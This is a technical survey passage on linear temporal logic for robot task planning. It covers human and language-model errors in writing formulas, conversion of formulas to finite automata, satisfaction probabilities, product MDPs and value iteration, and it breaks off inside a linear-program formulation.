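*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies the errors people make with LTL. The work began after a colloquium on robot planning, where the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor the rest of the audience pointed out. First, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions. The most productive questions then became a survey for three more groups: 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud.

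Participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The formulas were short, and 22 of the 29 researchers worked at least partly in formal methods. However, each researcher answered only two English-to-LTL questions, so the 28% is based on 58 answers.

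The most common error was a missing G, which matters less for co-safe tasks. Several others concern order:

- Some participants wrote "x and then y" as x ∧ y instead of x ∧ X y. With F in front, this becomes F(yellow ∧ red), which no run of the four-state example satisfies.
- Some wrote (x U y) ∧ F z where they needed x U (y ∧ F z). For instance, (¬unsafe U yellow) ∧ F red allows red before yellow.
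- Some assumed that F always refers to the first occurrence. For "red is on in exactly one state", two researchers and fifteen students wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which lets red go on and off any number of times before it stays off.

Keywords can add to the confusion. In Electrum, the language the students used, "after" stood for X and took one argument. Some students wrote it between two clauses, as in English, and the tool silently inserted an "and". The maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to make such formulas a syntax error.

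Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no concrete system to refer to and no solver for testing formulas, and that three of the four groups came from one course at one university. Practitioners with tools may do better, but a tool does not help if the designer has built the same misunderstanding into both the formula and the system it describes.

### How well language models translate

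Designers can ask a language model to write the formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested this on 5,900 pairs of an English sentence and a formula. They generated 897 different formulas at random, added 578 rewritings in positive normal form, and described each in English in four ways. They counted a translation as correct if it was true on exactly the same traces as the reference formula. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly, GPT-5.5 67%, GPT-5.4 59%, Mistral Medium 54% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47%.

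Success fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered little. Some formulas had up to 80 symbols, so the averages probably overstate the risk of failure for a task like "yellow, then red". However, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was only 48% when the sentences were rephrased as instructions to a robot among coloured regions.

Part of the measured error comes from the test itself. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. They did not review sentences for which at least one model's translation had been marked correct, so the correction could only raise scores.

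Other evaluations found lower accuracy. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples, and 50% to 65% of its LTL translations were still wrong, depending on the difficulty of the task. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) combined the best components of three translation systems and measured 26% to 60% accuracy from sentence to finished formula. The weak step was grounding, or matching phrases such as "the loading bay" to the right atomic propositions.

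Few evaluations sort the errors by kind. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) does. The most frequent errors were omitted parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly formulated propositions (29), formulas that can be true although the requirement is violated (23) and missing temporal operators (18). Wrong order is not a separate category, but a formula that lets the agent visit red too early would probably fall in the third, since it accepts runs it should reject.

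All these scores measure agreement with a reference formula, which may be only one of several reasonable readings. In Bayat and colleagues' prompt, the example answer for "eventually $p_1$ holds, and after that eventually $p_2$ holds" is F(p₁ ∧ F p₂). Under this convention, F(p₁ ∧ X F p₂) counts as wrong, even though it takes "after that" literally. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark with conflicting reference formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier evaluation, which accepted only the meaning an expert had intended, even for ambiguous sentences.

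The scores also do not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. A formula that differs from the reference on one unusual trace gets the same score as one that reverses the order of the goals. The scores do not account for the environment either, although four inequivalent formulas have the same effect in the four-state example. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of translation errors on the resulting controllers to future work.

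### Checking a formula before use

Automatic checks for syntax, satisfiability and non-triviality catch few of these errors, and all four formulas in the table above would pass them. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced syntactically correct formulas 94% of the time, and 86% of its outputs were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 28% had the intended meaning.

Translating the formula back into English is more informative. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed rules and ask the user to approve the translation before their tool computes a controller. A user will probably notice a missing goal or a wrong colour, but the translation can be as ambiguous as the original sentence. A literal rendering of F(yellow ∧ F red), "eventually yellow holds and eventually red holds", could equally describe F yellow ∧ F red. "Red does not hold until yellow holds" can be misread in a different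 way. About half of the 57 students in Greenman's second round, and 9 of the 11 in the last, took "until" to be satisfied even if its right-hand side never comes true.

Wang and colleagues automated the comparison by having one language model translate the formula back and another judge whether the result matched the instruction. They report detailed figures for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals and continuous signals. Given one wrong and one correct translation, the judge rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second check, which sampled five translations and measured how often they agreed, reached 66%, and the two together reached 71%. Disagreement between samples was a useful warning, since 78% of the inconsistent translations were wrong, but 37.5% of the consistent ones were wrong too. For LTL, the researchers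 required their system to let through wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions, which it could guarantee only by rejecting every translation.

Example traces can resolve the ambiguity. If a designer says whether "red, then yellow", "both at once" and "red, yellow, red" should each count as success, the three answers distinguish all four formulas in the table. For any two formulas that are not equivalent, a program can find a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, and show it to the designer. People also seem to judge traces more reliably than they write formulas. In the second round of their study, Greenman and colleagues attributed about one in eight trace judgements (64 of 513) to a misconception, while nearly half of the formulas written by the same students were wrong. They suspect that also asking for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it would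 have prevented some of the mistranslations into English.

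## Turning a formula into a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) records how much of a task remains, as one of finitely many states. It consists of

- a finite set $Q$ of states, including an initial state $q_0$;
- a transition function $\delta$, which gives exactly one next state $\delta(q,\sigma)$ for each state $q$ and each label $\sigma$ (a set of atomic propositions);
- a set of accepting states.

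The DFA reads a trace one label at a time, beginning with the label of the MDP's initial state. For a co-safe formula, it should reach an accepting state as soon as the labels read so far form a good prefix. Every extension of a good prefix is also good, so the DFA needs only one accepting state and never has to leave it.

### Formula progression

Progression, a technique that goes back to Bacchus and Kabanza, derives the states of the DFA from the formula. After each label, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for finite traces, which also work for infinite traces without the special cases for the last position. In the table, φ⁺ is what remains of φ after the label σ.

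| Formula | What remains after σ |
| --- | --- |
| true, false | the same formula |
| p | true if p belongs to σ, otherwise false |
| ¬p | false if p belongs to σ, otherwise true |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺ |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ⁺ ∨ ψ⁺ |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| F φ | φ⁺ ∨ F φ |

The rule for U follows from the fact that φ U ψ is true now exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next position. The rule for F is the special case in which φ is "true". Together, the rules ensure that a trace $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ satisfies a formula exactly when the trace $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ satisfies the formula that remains after $\sigma_0$.

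Applied to F(yellow ∧ F red), the rules give

$$(\text{yellow}^+ \wedge (\text{red}^+ \vee F\,\text{red})) \;\vee\; F(\text{yellow} \wedge F\,\text{red}).$$

If yellow is absent from the label, the left-hand part is false and the agent still owes the whole formula. If the label is {yellow}, the result is F red ∨ F(yellow ∧ F red). This simplifies to F red, because the second half implies the first. If the label is {yellow, red}, the result is "true" and the task is complete. Progressing F red in the same way gives F red again until red appears. The DFA therefore has three states:

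| State | Still owed | ∅ | {yellow} | {red} | {yellow, red} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q_0$ | F(yellow ∧ F red) | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_1$ | F red | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | nothing | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

On the trace ∅, ∅, {yellow}, {red}, {red}, …, the DFA is in $q_0$ after the first two labels, in $q_1$ after the third and in $q_2$ from the fourth on.

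For F(yellow ∧ X F red), the only entry that changes is {yellow, red}, which leads from $q_0$ to $q_1$ instead of $q_2$. The X postpones F red to the next position, so the red in the current label does not count. The four-state example never uses this transition because no state is both yellow and red.

The other two candidate formulas for "first yellow, then red" each need a fourth state. For F yellow ∧ F red, the fourth state means that the agent has visited red but not yellow. For (¬red U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red), progression turns the formula into "false" if red comes before yellow, and this "false" is the fourth state, from which the DFA can never reach acceptance.

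### The number of states

Progression yields finitely many states only if one merges equivalent formulas. Without simplification, a second yellow would turn F red ∨ F(yellow ∧ F red) into F red ∨ F red ∨ F(yellow ∧ F red), and each further yellow would add another F red. Winkler and colleagues note that a single step can double the length of a formula. The usual remedy is propositional equivalence, which treats each temporal subformula as a true-or-false unknown and merges two formulas if they agree for all values of the unknowns. In the example, this test cannot detect that F(yellow ∧ F red) implies F red, so $q_1$ keeps the name F red ∨ F(yellow ∧ F red) instead of F red, but the DFA still has three states.

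For $n$ goals in a fixed order, the nested formula $F(g_1 \wedge F(g_2 \wedge \ldots))$ needs a DFA with $n+1$ states, one for each number of goals reached so far. If the agent may visit the goals in any order, the formula $F g_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge F g_n$ needs $2^n$ states, one for each set of goals still to be visited. To see why fewer states are not enough, suppose a goal remains to be visited after one history but not after another. Visiting all the other goals would then complete the task only after the second history, so the DFA must be in different states after the two histories. For ten goals, the fixed order needs 11 states and the free order needs 1,024.

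Partial orders lie in between. With two independent sequences of five goals each, the DFA has to track the position in both, which takes 6 × 6 = 36 states. A deadline also adds states, because the DFA has to count steps. "Red within $n$ transitions" needs $n+3$ states, one for each number of transitions left from $n$ to 0, plus one for success and one for failure.

Wells and colleagues measured this growth for robots that had to reach $n$ goals in any order and avoid some places. Their DFAs had $2^n+2$ states, which is 10 for three goals, 258 for eight and 1,026 for ten. Planning pairs the states of the DFA with those of the MDP, so eight goals on a grid of 100 × 100 cells led to about 2.6 million pairs. A designer who does not care about the order could reduce the number of pairs by fixing one, but the agent may then be less likely to succeed.

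### The doubly exponential worst case

Some formulas need far more states. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton accepting all good prefixes of a co-safe formula of length $m$ may need $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{m})}}$ states, and that $2^{2^{O(m)}}$ are always enough. The upper bound follows from progression, because every formula it produces is built from subformulas of the original using "and" and "or". The number of subformulas is at most proportional to $m$, and $k$ subformulas can be combined in at most $2^{2^k}$ ways that are not propositionally equivalent.

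For the lower bound, Kupferman and Vardi consider sequences of the symbols 0, 1, # and &. A sequence succeeds if the $n$ bits after the first & form a word that appeared before it, or if something other than $n$ bits follows the first &. A formula of length proportional to $n^2$ can express this condition, which is why the bound contains a square root. Suppose a word has appeared in one history but not in another. If both continue with & and that word, the first succeeds and the second fails, so a DFA must be in different states after the two histories. It therefore needs a separate state for every set of words that may have appeared. There are $2^n$ words and $2^{2^n}$ such sets, which means 256 sets for three-bit words and more than four billion for five-bit words.

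Ordinary tasks rarely have this structure, because they do not require the agent to repeat an arbitrary part of its own past. The result still rules out a translation that produces small automata for all co-safe formulas. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a translation from arbitrary LTL formulas to deterministic automata of doubly exponential size, which is asymptotically optimal, so full LTL is no worse in the worst case. Co-safe formulas have the advantage that a run succeeds once it reaches one accepting state, whereas acceptance in automata for full LTL depends on which states a run visits infinitely often.

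### Informative prefixes and late verdicts

An automaton may recognise success later than necessary. The earlier example

$$F(\text{yellow} \wedge (X\,\text{red} \vee X\,\neg\text{red}))$$

is equivalent to F yellow, so a prefix that ends at the first yellow is already good. However, progression through {yellow} gives

$$\text{red} \vee \neg\text{red} \vee F(\text{yellow} \wedge (X\,\text{red} \vee X\,\neg\text{red})).$$

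A program that only simplifies expressions containing "true" or "false" keeps this as a separate state and reaches "true" after the next label, whatever that label is.

Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix informative if the rules for the individual operators are enough to settle every obligation within it. When the formula is progressed through such a prefix, it becomes "true" by those rules alone. Testing whether a prefix is informative takes time proportional to the prefix's length times the formula's length.

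This leads to two standards for an automaton:

- A **tight** automaton accepts exactly the good prefixes.
- A **fine** automaton accepts only good prefixes, and at least one for every trace that satisfies the formula.

Kupferman and Vardi prove that every trace satisfying a formula of the co-safe grammar has an informative prefix. (They state the result for the negated, safe formulas.) Progression with simple simplifications therefore always produces a fine automaton for such a formula. This can fail for formulas outside the grammar, such as the earlier example F yellow ∧ (G p ∨ F ¬p). That formula is equivalent to F yellow, but if p holds forever, progression never removes the bracketed part and no prefix is informative.

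In a fine DFA, the delay is always shorter than the number of states. Once the labels form a good prefix, every continuation satisfies the formula, so every continuation must lead to acceptance. If the DFA could take as many steps as it has states without accepting, it would repeat a state, and some continuation could then loop forever without being accepted.

A delay does not affect the probability of satisfying the formula over an infinite run, because the DFA eventually accepts every run that satisfies it, but it lowers the probability of acceptance within a fixed horizon. Suppose the agent in the four-state example searches whenever it is at start. It reaches yellow within $n$ transitions with probability $1 - 0.5^n$, but the late automaton accepts within $n$ transitions only with probability $1 - 0.5^{n-1}$. Both probabilities approach 1 as $n$ grows, but for $n = 2$ they are 0.75 and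 0.5, so a check with the late automaton wrongly rejects the policy if the threshold is 0.7. Such a check can underestimate the probability of satisfying the formula within the horizon but never overestimate it, because a fine automaton accepts only good prefixes.

The delay is easy to remove from a DFA by marking a state as accepting if every infinite continuation from it leads to acceptance. Ordinary DFA minimisation does not remove the delay, because it preserves exactly which prefixes the automaton accepts. Testing for propositional equivalence would also remove the delay in this example, because red ∨ ¬red is true for either value of red.

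Nondeterministic fine automata can be much smaller than tight ones. Kupferman and Lampert illustrate this in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* with sequences of the symbols 1 to $n$ and &. A sequence succeeds if the symbol after the first & is another & or a number that has already appeared. With $n = 3$, the sequence 1, 2, &, 2 succeeds. The sequence 1, 2, 3, & is also a good prefix, because every next symbol leads to success. To recognise such prefixes, an automaton has to track which numbers have appeared, which takes at least $2^n$ states. An automaton that waits for one more symbol needs only a number of states proportional to $n$, if it can guess the decisive number in advance. Kupferman and Lampert prove that every safe LTL formula has a fine automaton of only exponential size, and the same holds for co-safe formulas.

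### Why the automaton must not guess

Such small automata are nondeterministic, meaning that they can have several next states for the same label. They accept a trace if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. A program can check a recorded trace by trying all the choices. When such an automaton is combined with an MDP, however, the policy has to choose the automaton's next state as well as the agent's action, and it has to do so before the random outcomes that determine which choice was right.

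The formula X red ∨ X ¬red, which is true on every run, shows the problem in the four-state example. A nondeterministic automaton can handle it by choosing one side of the "or" at the first label and checking that side at the second. If the agent takes the shortcut, it reaches red with probability 0.9 and the trap with probability 0.1. The best choice is then X red, which is right with probability 0.9, so the combined model gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9 instead of 1.

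*On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) gives an example with a larger error. A random process produces 0s and 1s until a dollar sign appears, and then only dollar signs. A run succeeds if a 1 comes immediately before the first dollar sign. (Runs without a dollar sign also count, but they have probability 0.) The true probability of success is 1/4. The nondeterministic automaton has to guess which 1 comes immediately before the first dollar sign. This can't be predicted, so the best policy succeeds with probability only 1/8 in the combined model.

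A DFA avoids the problem because it has no nondeterministic choices to resolve. Some nondeterministic automata are also safe to use. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton good-for-MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the combined model equals the highest probability of producing a trace that the automaton accepts. Every deterministic automaton is good-for-MDPs.

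For co-safe tasks, this weaker condition may save few states. Schewe and Tang consider sequences in which the $n$-th symbol before the first dollar sign is a 1, with anything allowed afterwards. A nondeterministic automaton needs $n+2$ states, because it can guess which 1 is $n$ symbols before the dollar sign. A good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least $2^n$, and so does a DFA, which has to track the last $n$ symbols. For $n = 10$, the nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states and the other two need at least 1,024. Since a DFA is also simpler to work with, it is the natural choice for co-safe formulas.

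### Translation tools

In 2020, Wells and colleagues compared several tools on their robot tasks. The built-in translator of PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, could translate tasks with up to nine goals in any order, and Spot could translate tasks with up to ten. MONA, which builds DFAs directly, handled 17 goals in 8.6 seconds, but the resulting file was larger than 10 GB. The DFAs were about half the size of the automata that PRISM built for infinite traces (514 states against 1,027 for nine goals).

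*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer translation in Spot for obligation formulas, a class that includes all formulas of the co-safe grammar. The translation builds an automaton using progression with propositional equivalence and then minimises it. For a co-safe formula, the minimal automaton has a single state for "already satisfied", so it accepts as soon as the formula is satisfied. On 494 formulas from the literature, with a limit of 60 seconds each, Spot 2.15 was clearly faster than Spot 2.14, and minimisation added almost no time. The comparison also included ltl3tela and Owl, neither of which guarantees a minimal automaton.

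Much of the improvement comes from how Spot stores the transitions. With $k$ atomic propositions there are $2^k$ labels, or more than a million for $k = 20$, so a table like the one above soon becomes impractical. Spot 2.15 uses a multi-terminal binary decision diagram, which tests one proposition at a time until it reaches the next state. From $q_0$, it tests yellow first. If yellow is false, the next state is $q_0$ regardless of red. If yellow is true, it tests red to choose between $q_1$ and $q_2$. States can share parts of the diagram. The measured times include the slow conversion of the result back to an explicit list of transitions, so programs that use the diagram directly gain more.

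*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) extends the use of DFAs to full LTL by breaking formulas into parts that DFAs can handle. The worst case remains doubly exponential, but a program can minimise each intermediate DFA.

Spot also lets a designer inspect the automaton for a formula. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) recommends this for students, who can vary a formula and watch the automaton change. Inspecting the automaton also helps a designer check a specification. For example, the transition for {yellow, red} shows whether a simultaneous visit counts, which is easy to overlook in the formula.

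For very large formulas, it can be better not to build the whole automaton. Winkler and colleagues compared building a DFA in advance with progressing the formula as the labels of a single trace arrive. Their practical test used 3,637 formula-trace pairs from business process records. Each formula was a conjunction of many rules over finite traces, and each method had 180 seconds per pair.

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time when completed |
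| --- | --- | --- |
| DFA built by Lydia | 2,621 | 0.09 s |
| DFA built by Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression only | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Spot and progression in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

Spot was the fastest method when it finished, but both DFA methods failed on 28% of the pairs, almost always while building the automaton. Progression failed on 3%. The medians somewhat exaggerate the difference in speed, because progression also completed harder cases. The parallel version monitors the trace by progression until the DFA is ready, then switches to the DFA.

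These figures are for checking a single trace, whereas a planner has to consider every trace the MDP can produce. Progression can still help because it lets the planner create automaton states only when its search through the MDP reaches them. In the four-state example, the planner would never need to compute a transition for {yellow, red}.

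## Satisfaction probability and the threshold

A DFA determines whether a single run has completed the task, while a threshold ν concerns all the runs a policy can produce, weighted by how likely they are. Adding up the probabilities of individual infinite runs does not work in general. For example, an agent that searches for yellow, goes back and searches again forever has uncountably many possible runs, each with probability 0.

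### The probability of a set of runs

The standard solution starts from finite beginnings. For a finite beginning $w = s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the cylinder set $\text{Cyl}(w)$ contains every infinite run that starts with $w$. Its probability is the probability of $w$ itself:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{Cyl}(w)) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_i)\; T(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}).$$

As Wells and colleagues note, these values determine the probability of every set that can be built from cylinder sets using complements and countable unions. This follows from Carathéodory's extension theorem, by which exactly one probability measure on those sets agrees with the values. Under this measure, the probability of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities.

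For a co-safe formula φ, the set of satisfying runs has a simple form. Call a finite beginning of a run minimal if its trace is a good prefix and no shorter beginning of the same run has this property. Every satisfying run has exactly one minimal beginning. The cylinder sets of two different minimal beginnings are disjoint, because a run in both would have two minimal beginnings. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so

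$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi) = \sum_{w \text{ minimal}} \Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{Cyl}(w)).$$

This is the satisfaction probability of φ under the policy π.

Take F(yellow ∧ F red) and the policy "search until yellow, then cross" in the four-state example. A minimal beginning consists of $k$ steps at start, then yellow, then red, for some $k \ge 1$. Its probability is $0.5^k \times 0.8$, so the satisfaction probability is

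$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.5^k \times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

The agent finds yellow and then falls into the trap with probability 0.2. In the one remaining run, the agent searches forever. This run has probability 0 because $0.5^k$ approaches 0 as $k$ grows.

Li and Fu (2019), in *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints*, write the satisfaction probability as the expected number of beginnings of a run that satisfy the formula. Taken literally, this sum counts a successful run again at every later step, because every extension of a satisfying beginning also satisfies the formula. The sum must therefore count only minimal beginnings. Their planning method avoids the repeated counting by giving the agent a reward of 1 when the DFA first accepts and nothing afterwards, so the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability.

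### Three questions about one threshold

The highest and lowest satisfaction probabilities over all policies are

$$\Pr{}^{\max}(\varphi) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi), \qquad \Pr{}^{\min}(\varphi) = \inf_{\pi} \Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi).$$

In the example, the maximum is 0.9, as calculated below. The minimum is 0, because an agent that takes the shortcut immediately can never visit yellow.

A policy meets the threshold if $\Pr^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge \nu$. Three questions involve this inequality, and their answers can differ. The table uses ν = 0.85.

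| Question | Condition | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this policy meet ν? | $\Pr^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge \nu$ | no for "search until yellow, then cross", which reaches 0.8 |
| Does some policy meet ν? | $\Pr^{\max}(\varphi) \ge \nu$ | yes, because the maximum is 0.9 |
| Do all policies meet ν? | $\Pr^{\min}(\varphi) \ge \nu$ | no, because the minimum is 0 |

A supervisor who receives a finished policy checks whether that policy meets ν, while a planner checks whether any policy does. A supervisor who does not know how the agent will choose its actions cares whether every policy meets ν, and often some do not. For example, switching off the shortcut until the agent has visited yellow leaves the minimum satisfaction probability at 0, because the agent can still move between start and yellow forever.

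A threshold below the maximum satisfaction probability leaves room for a second aim. In *Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Bharadwaj, Ahmadi and colleagues (2018) require a Mars rover to complete a co-safe task within a fixed number of steps with at least a given probability. Among the policies that do so, the planner looks for one that relies as little as possible on data from a scouting helicopter. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* instead requires the maximum probability, and the principal minimises the payments that lead the agent to attain it. Lacerda and colleagues also maximise the probability, and they note that the designer has to supply a threshold beforehand.

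If the maximum satisfaction probability is below ν, no policy can meet the threshold, and the designer has to change the task, the environment or the threshold. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska study this situation in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*. Their simulated robot has to visit three regions of a 10 × 10 grid in a fixed order without hitting an obstacle. The best policy succeeds with probability only 0.36, mainly because one region is hard to reach. They then let the robot treat an ordinary cell as one of the regions, at a cost of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the region. With an expected cost of 1.9, the robot could skip the difficult region and succeed with probability 0.88. With an expected cost of 5.7, the probability was 1, but the robot never left its initial position, so the revised task no longer required anything useful.

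### What the threshold does not promise

The threshold does not constrain the outcome of any single run. If a policy has satisfaction probability 0.9, the outcome of one delivery can neither confirm nor refute that figure. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska checked their calculated probabilities with 1,000 simulations, and the results were within 2% of them. For a probability of 0.36, the standard error of 1,000 independent runs is about 1.5 percentage points, so a closer match would have been partly due to chance.

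The satisfaction probability also doesn't measure how long the agent takes. If the agent finds yellow and goes back a thousand times before it takes the shortcut, its satisfaction probability is 0.9, the same as if it had gone back once. If time matters, the designer can add a deadline to the formula or minimise the expected time as a separate objective.

Lacerda and colleagues do the latter in a simulated office. The robot must check three rooms, each behind a door that is open with probability 0.9, and avoid a fire exit until it has checked them all. The direct route ends at the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the robot takes a detour. It succeeds with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 for successful runs and 14.58 for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because a closed door leaves the robot with less to do.

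Failures can also differ in ways that the satisfaction probability does not show. An agent that moves between start and yellow forever and an agent that takes the shortcut at once both have satisfaction probability 0. The first never enters a dangerous corridor, while the second falls into the trap with probability 0.1 and otherwise arrives at red without the parcel. A supervisor who cares about the difference needs another formula with its own threshold.

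A formula can also count different outcomes as successes. Lacerda and colleagues used a real robot for deliveries in an office building in Milton Keynes. Their formula counts the task as complete if the receiver takes the object, if the robot returns it to the sender, or if the sender never puts anything in the basket. In each case, the robot must then move to one of several permitted locations. This is a sensible task for the robot, but its satisfaction probability includes outcomes in which nothing is delivered.

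### Probability 1 and satisfaction on every run

The policy "always search at start" satisfies the formula F yellow with probability 1, although a run in which every search fails violates the formula. Such a run is possible because each search can fail, but it has probability 0.

Satisfying a co-safe formula on every run is a stronger requirement than satisfying it with probability 1. If a policy satisfies the formula on every run of a finite MDP, it always succeeds within some fixed number of steps. Otherwise, by König's lemma, as with finitary formulas, some run of the policy would have no beginning that guarantees satisfaction. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 may have no such bound. If each search found yellow with probability 0.001, the satisfaction probability of F yellow would still be 1, but the agent would need 1,000 searches on average.

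### The product MDP

Summing over minimal beginnings is practical for one simple policy. To compare all policies, one combines the MDP with the DFA, so that a single state contains both the agent's position and its progress. For an MDP with states $S$ and a DFA with states $Q$, the product MDP has

- the states $S \times Q$;
- the initial state $(s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)))$;
- in each state $(s,q)$, the actions available in $s$;
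- the transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ if $q' = \delta(q, L(s'))$, and 0 otherwise;
- as accepting states, all pairs $(s,q)$ in which $q$ is accepting.

The DFA has exactly one next state for each label, so every run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product. The two runs have the same probability because the DFA adds no randomness. The product run reaches an accepting state exactly when the original run has a good prefix. The satisfaction probability of the formula is therefore the probability of reaching a set of states, and computing this is a standard problem for MDPs.

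The DFA has to read the initial label before the agent acts. If the agent began in a yellow room and the product started in $(s_0, q_0)$, the DFA would miss that visit. Bharadwaj and colleagues define their product this way. The omission has no effect in the four-state example because the label of start is empty and leaves the DFA in $q_0$.

Another easy mistake is to read the initial label twice. The definitions printed by Wells and colleagues and by Li and Fu apply the first DFA step to $L(s_0)$, but then use the label $L(s)$ of the state the agent leaves instead of the label $L(s')$ of the state it enters. With the formula yellow ∧ X yellow, an agent that starts in yellow and leaves at once would then count as successful, because yellow is read twice. One can either start in $q_0$ and read each state's label on leaving it, or read the initial label first and every later label on entering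 the state, as long as one convention is used throughout.

For F(yellow ∧ F red), the three-state DFA is in $q_0$ before the agent has visited yellow, in $q_1$ afterwards and in $q_2$ when the task is complete. The product with the four-state MDP has 12 states. The agent can reach seven of them and has a choice of action in three of those seven.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
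| (start, $q_0$) | search | (yellow, $q_1$) 0.5, (start, $q_0$) 0.5 |
| (start, $q_0$) | shortcut | (red, $q_0$) 0.9, (trap, $q_0$) 0.1 |
| (yellow, $q_1$) | cross | (red, $q_2$) 0.8, (trap, $q_1$) 0.2 |
| (yellow, $q_1$) | back | (start, $q_1$) 1 |
| (start, $q_1$) | search | (yellow, $q_1$) 0.5, (start, $q_1$) 0.5 |
| (start, $q_1$) | shortcut | (red, $q_2$) 0.9, (trap, $q_1$) 0.1 |

The accepting state is (red, $q_2$). The other three, (red, $q_0$), (trap, $q_0$) and (trap, $q_1$), are dead ends.

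Taking the shortcut ruins the task in (start, $q_0$) but completes it with probability 0.9 in (start, $q_1$). A Markov reward on the original four states cannot express this difference, but a reward of 1 for entering (red, $q_2$) in the product can.

### The optimality equations

Let $V(s,q)$ be the highest probability of reaching an accepting state from $(s,q)$. It equals 1 if $q$ is accepting. Otherwise it satisfies

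$$V(s,q) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\; V(s', \delta(q, L(s'))).$$

These equations can have several solutions, and $V$ is the least non-negative one. One reason is dead ends such as (trap, $q_1$), whose only equation is $V(\text{trap}, q_1) = V(\text{trap}, q_1)$, which every number satisfies. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* notes that a graph search can find all states from which no policy can reach the goal, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. One can then set their values to 0.

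Even with the dead ends set to 0, the equations may have several solutions. For example, they are also satisfied when (start, $q_0$), (yellow, $q_1$) and (start, $q_1$) all have the value 1. Going back from yellow appears to be worth 1 because start is worth 1, and searching from start appears to be worth 1 because both outcomes are. This reasoning is circular, because the agent could move between the two places forever without reaching red. The least solution excludes such values.

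To see why, let $V_0$ be 1 on accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Inserting $V_0$ into the right-hand side of the equations gives $V_1$, inserting $V_1$ gives $V_2$, and so on. Then $V_n$ is the highest probability of reaching an accepting state within $n$ transitions. These values never decrease as $n$ grows, and they converge to $V$. Any non-negative solution $W$ of the equations is at least $V_0$. Inserting larger values on the right never gives smaller results, so $W$ is also at least every later $V_n$, and therefore at least their limit $V$.

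Lacerda and colleagues use this procedure, called value iteration, in their planner. Each $V_n$ is a lower bound on the true value, so once the bound for the initial state reaches ν, some policy must meet the threshold. A bound below ν is inconclusive because it may still rise. Wells and colleagues therefore object that planners that only compute lower bounds may be unable to show, for example, that no policy has a success probability of at least 95%. In the example, the bound for (start, $q_0$) approaches 0.9 without reaching it. With ν = 0.9, a policy that meets the threshold exists, but value iteration alone never confirms this.

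A linear program gives the exact value:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{(s,q)} V(s,q)$$

subject to

- $V(s,q) = 1$ if $q$ is accepting;
- $V(s,q) \ge 0$ otherwise;
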